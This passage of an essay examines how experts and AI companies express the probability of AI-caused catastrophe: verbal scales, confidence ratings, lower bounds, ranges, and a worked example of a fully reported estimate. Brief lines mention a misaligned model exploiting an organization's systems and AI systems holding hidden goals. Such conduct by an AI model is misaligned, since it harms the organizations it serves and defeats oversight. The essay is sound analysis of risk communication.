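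If Hubinger's figure were 11 percent, an intelligence analyst using the profession's official terms would have to call extinction within ten years "very unlikely", and a climate scientist using theirs would call it "unlikely". These terms describe only how likely something is, not how bad it would be. A government that read only "very unlikely" might therefore give the danger no further thought, although an 11 percent chance of everyone dying would justify a very large effort to prevent it.

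The climate panel rates its confidence in a finding separately from the finding's probability. It judges whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether expert agreement is low, medium or high, then combines the two into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". For AI catastrophe, the evidence would presumably be limited and the agreement low, so confidence would be low whether the estimated probability was 1 percent or 90 percent.

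The panel tells authors to report low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and to explain why they are reporting them. AI catastrophe would surely qualify. Ben's estimate could then appear as "very likely (90 percent), low confidence", so that a reader can see both what Ben thinks and how weak the public evidence is.

American analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because a reader could take "very likely, with low confidence" to mean "perhaps not so likely". Governments must still decide how to act on both ratings together, and *Climate Change Assessments* approaches this problem with a formal model of decision-making.

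### "Very low" and "low" risk

AI companies also describe risk in words. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and dangers, use labels such as "very low" and "low" for the risk from misalignment. In August, the company rated as low the risk that a misaligned model could exploit the systems of a powerful organization, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. The company said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

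Neither official scale defines "low risk". A reader who took "very low" to mean "very unlikely" would read it as up to 10 percent on the climate panel's scale and 5 to 20 percent on the American one. An engineer might expect "very low" to mean one in a million, which is a factor of 100,000 below the panel's upper limit.

The word "risk" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the probability of harm or the probability and damage combined. A company could rate a risk as low because an accident is improbable or because its models could do only limited damage. If the label changes from "very low" to "low", readers learn that the company is more worried, but they can't tell whether the probability has doubled or grown a hundredfold. The company would be more useful to readers if it gave a numerical ceiling, such as "below 1 percent while this model is in use", and named the harm it covers.

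Hubinger's follow-up also described the risk from current models as "low". This is consistent with his estimate of over 10 percent, which covers ten years and includes systems that nobody has built. Coxon made the same distinction when he told CNN there was no risk of extinction "right now", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

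Labels change in retelling as easily as numbers do. Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* changed "low" to "minimal". If Anthropic had published a ceiling of 1 percent, a journalist who wrote "minimal" could at least have included that figure.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Some experts avoid giving ranges because they fear losing people's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four experiments and a field experiment on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. They read short news-style texts on subjects including climate change and immigration. Some texts expressed uncertainty as a numerical range and others in words.

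Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly. People's existing opinions on a subject affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty. For example, people who already distrusted immigration figures didn't react more harshly to a range than others did.

A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, compared a range with a general statement that uncertainty exists. In both of its studies, the general statement reduced trust in the information more than the range did, and in one it also reduced trust in the source. These results favor giving a range over a remark such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

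Earlier research on environmental health risks had more mixed results. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes studies in which 25 to 49 percent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took it as a sign of the opposite. In focus groups on breast cancer screening, a graph with a range around the estimate confused less educated women and lowered their trust. More educated women generally wanted patients to see it.

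People may react differently to a range for the probability of AI catastrophe than to one for an official immigration figure. The immigration range is fairly narrow, and readers know that statisticians counted real people. A range of 10 to 90 percent for a catastrophe that has never happened could make readers think the expert knows nothing. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a range doesn't automatically destroy trust, but weaker evidence about how people react to such a wide range.

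### What rounding loses

Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when people replace numbers with broad categories. They rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events from a large tournament to the midpoints of categories, including those on the American intelligence scale. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate than the originals when scored against actual outcomes.

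This loss also occurred with less extreme probabilities and with questions that looked further ahead. A forecaster who gives one event a 60 percent chance and another 75 percent usually knows something that calling both "likely" would hide. But nobody can run the same test on forecasts of AI catastrophe.

Decimals can imply more precision than anyone's judgment supports. Ben's formula gives 90.1 percent, but it assumes a 10 percent chance of coordination. He couldn't seriously defend that figure over 9 or 11 percent, which would change the total to 91.0 or 89.2 percent. He should report "about 90 percent". Likewise, the forum author could have rounded 17.42 percent to "about 17 percent" without losing any meaningful information.

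Decimal places matter more when a probability is close to 0 or 100 percent. Rounding a 99.9 percent probability of extinction up to 100 would rule out survival, and raising it to 99.99 would cut the chance of survival by a factor of ten. Someone who reports 99.99 percent therefore needs a reason to choose it over 99.9, and few arguments about AI are reliable enough to provide one.

The 0.38 percent from the tournament, by contrast, is the median answer from a group of superforecasters, and a survey report should state it accurately. But it would be a mistake to treat the second decimal place as information about AI.

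### Lower bounds

Hubinger's "over 10 percent" is a lower bound, consistent with both 11 percent and 90 percent. Listeners will probably assume a figure close to 10 percent, because someone who believed 40 percent would usually say so. Headlines that drop the word "over" present 10 percent as Hubinger's estimate.

A list of estimates becomes hard to read when it mixes bounds with ranges. The one that Shendruk printed includes these:

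- Sam Altman: over 0 percent
- Dario Amodei: 10 to 25 percent
- Elon Musk: 10 to 30 percent
- Dan Hendrycks: over 80 percent
- Eliezer Yudkowsky: over 95 percent

Altman's "over 0 percent" could mean any probability above zero, including 96 percent, so it doesn't establish that he is the least worried person on the list, although he appears to be. Calculating an average from this list would require inventing numbers for three of the five people.

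A lower bound is enough when a decision depends only on whether the risk exceeds a certain level and the bound is at least that high. If a government would pay for a safety program at any risk above 1 percent, it can decide based on an estimate of "over 10 percent". A government whose threshold is 30 percent can't.

Speakers may also prefer a low bound because it is easier to defend and sounds less alarming. If many experts do this, the public will remember their minimums as best guesses. A cautious speaker could say "at least 10 percent, and my best guess is 20", which gives both the defensible minimum and the estimate.

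Carlsmith's figure is also a lower bound because it covers only one route to catastrophe. Readers who see "at least" need to know whether the speaker calculated a minimum or is just reluctant to name a number.

### Ranges such as 10 to 90 percent

The alignment researcher Jan Leike gave his P(doom) in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, as more than 10 percent and less than 90. This range isn't empty, because it excludes both LeCun's 0.01 percent and Yampolskiy's 99.9. But a range can stand for several different things:

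- The estimates of different people. One expert may say 10 percent and another 90.
- The risk in different futures. It may be 10 percent if states coordinate and 90 percent if they don't.
- The limits within which one person expects an estimate to stay after studying the question further.
- A set of probabilities that a person cannot choose between.

Each meaning of a range calls for a different response. A reader could examine why the experts disagree, work for the safer future, or pay for more research. If the range is a set of probabilities, the reader also needs a rule for deciding what to do. A reader told only "10 to 90 percent" can't tell which response makes sense.

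International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports that Amodei declined to give a single number for the risk because it would make the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice". He said the chance of something going wrong is "very low" on the right path, but on the wrong path it could be even higher than the figure under discussion. Listeners learn what the risk depends on, but not how low "very low" is or which path Amodei expects.

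Hinton has attached a similar message to a narrow range, 10 to 20 percent. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reports that he means the range to convey that extinction is a serious possibility, but also that people will probably be fine if they do the right thing. Readers could not infer the second part from the numbers. The narrow range also does not imply good evidence. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* quotes him as calling 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" and adding that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one.

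The width of a range in percentage points can also mislead. Measured in odds, 0.1 to 10 percent is a wider range than 10 to 90 percent, because the odds increase by a factor of 111 across the first and 81 across the second. Someone who gives the first range therefore expresses at least as much uncertainty as Leike did with the second.

### One estimate, reported in full

Suppose Ben has told a reporter, "My P(doom) is 90 percent." His earlier assumptions allow him to say much more, once he adds a date, a range and some tests:

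> I put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by the end of 2100 at about 90 percent. By that I mean human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. I think there is a 10 percent chance that the leading states agree to limit AI development and keep to the agreement. The risk would be about 10 percent if they do and 99 percent if they don't. These are my own judgments after reading the arguments on both sides, not the output of a tested model, and they already allow for the chance that I have misunderstood the problem. The chance of an agreement could reasonably be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent, which would put the total risk between 95 and 81 percent. I don't expect another month of reading to move my estimate by more than 5 points, but political news could move it much further. I give a lasting agreement by the end of 2030 about a 5 percent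 chance. If it happens, my estimate will fall to 10 percent. If there is none by then, I will think an agreement less likely and raise my estimate to about 95 percent. I would also lower the risk without an agreement from 99 to 80 percent if researchers learned to detect hidden goals reliably in the most capable AI systems.

Other people can check whether these statements are consistent. The two possible estimates in 2030, weighted by their chances, should average to today's 90 percent, and they do (0.053 × 10 + 0.947 × 94.6 ≈ 90). Ben's range covers only his uncertainty about politics. If he were also unsure of the 10 and 99 percent figures, he would need a wider range.

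Ben says his estimate would fall from 99 percent to 80 if researchers learned to detect hidden goals. To be consistent, he can't think they have more than a 5 percent chance of doing so. At 5 percent, his estimate if they fail would have to be 100 percent for the average to be 99 (0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 100). If he thinks they have a one in five chance, he should lower the 99 percent now.

The tests also partly address an objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who told Scripps News that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Nobody can check Ben's 90 percent before 2100, but in 2030 people can check whether states have reached an agreement and whether Ben has changed his estimate as he promised. That would test his political judgment and his consistency, but not his view of what superintelligence would do.

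Most news reports have no room for four paragraphs. A reporter with space for only one sentence could write, "Ben puts the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 90 percent, but at 10 percent if the leading states make and keep an agreement to limit AI."
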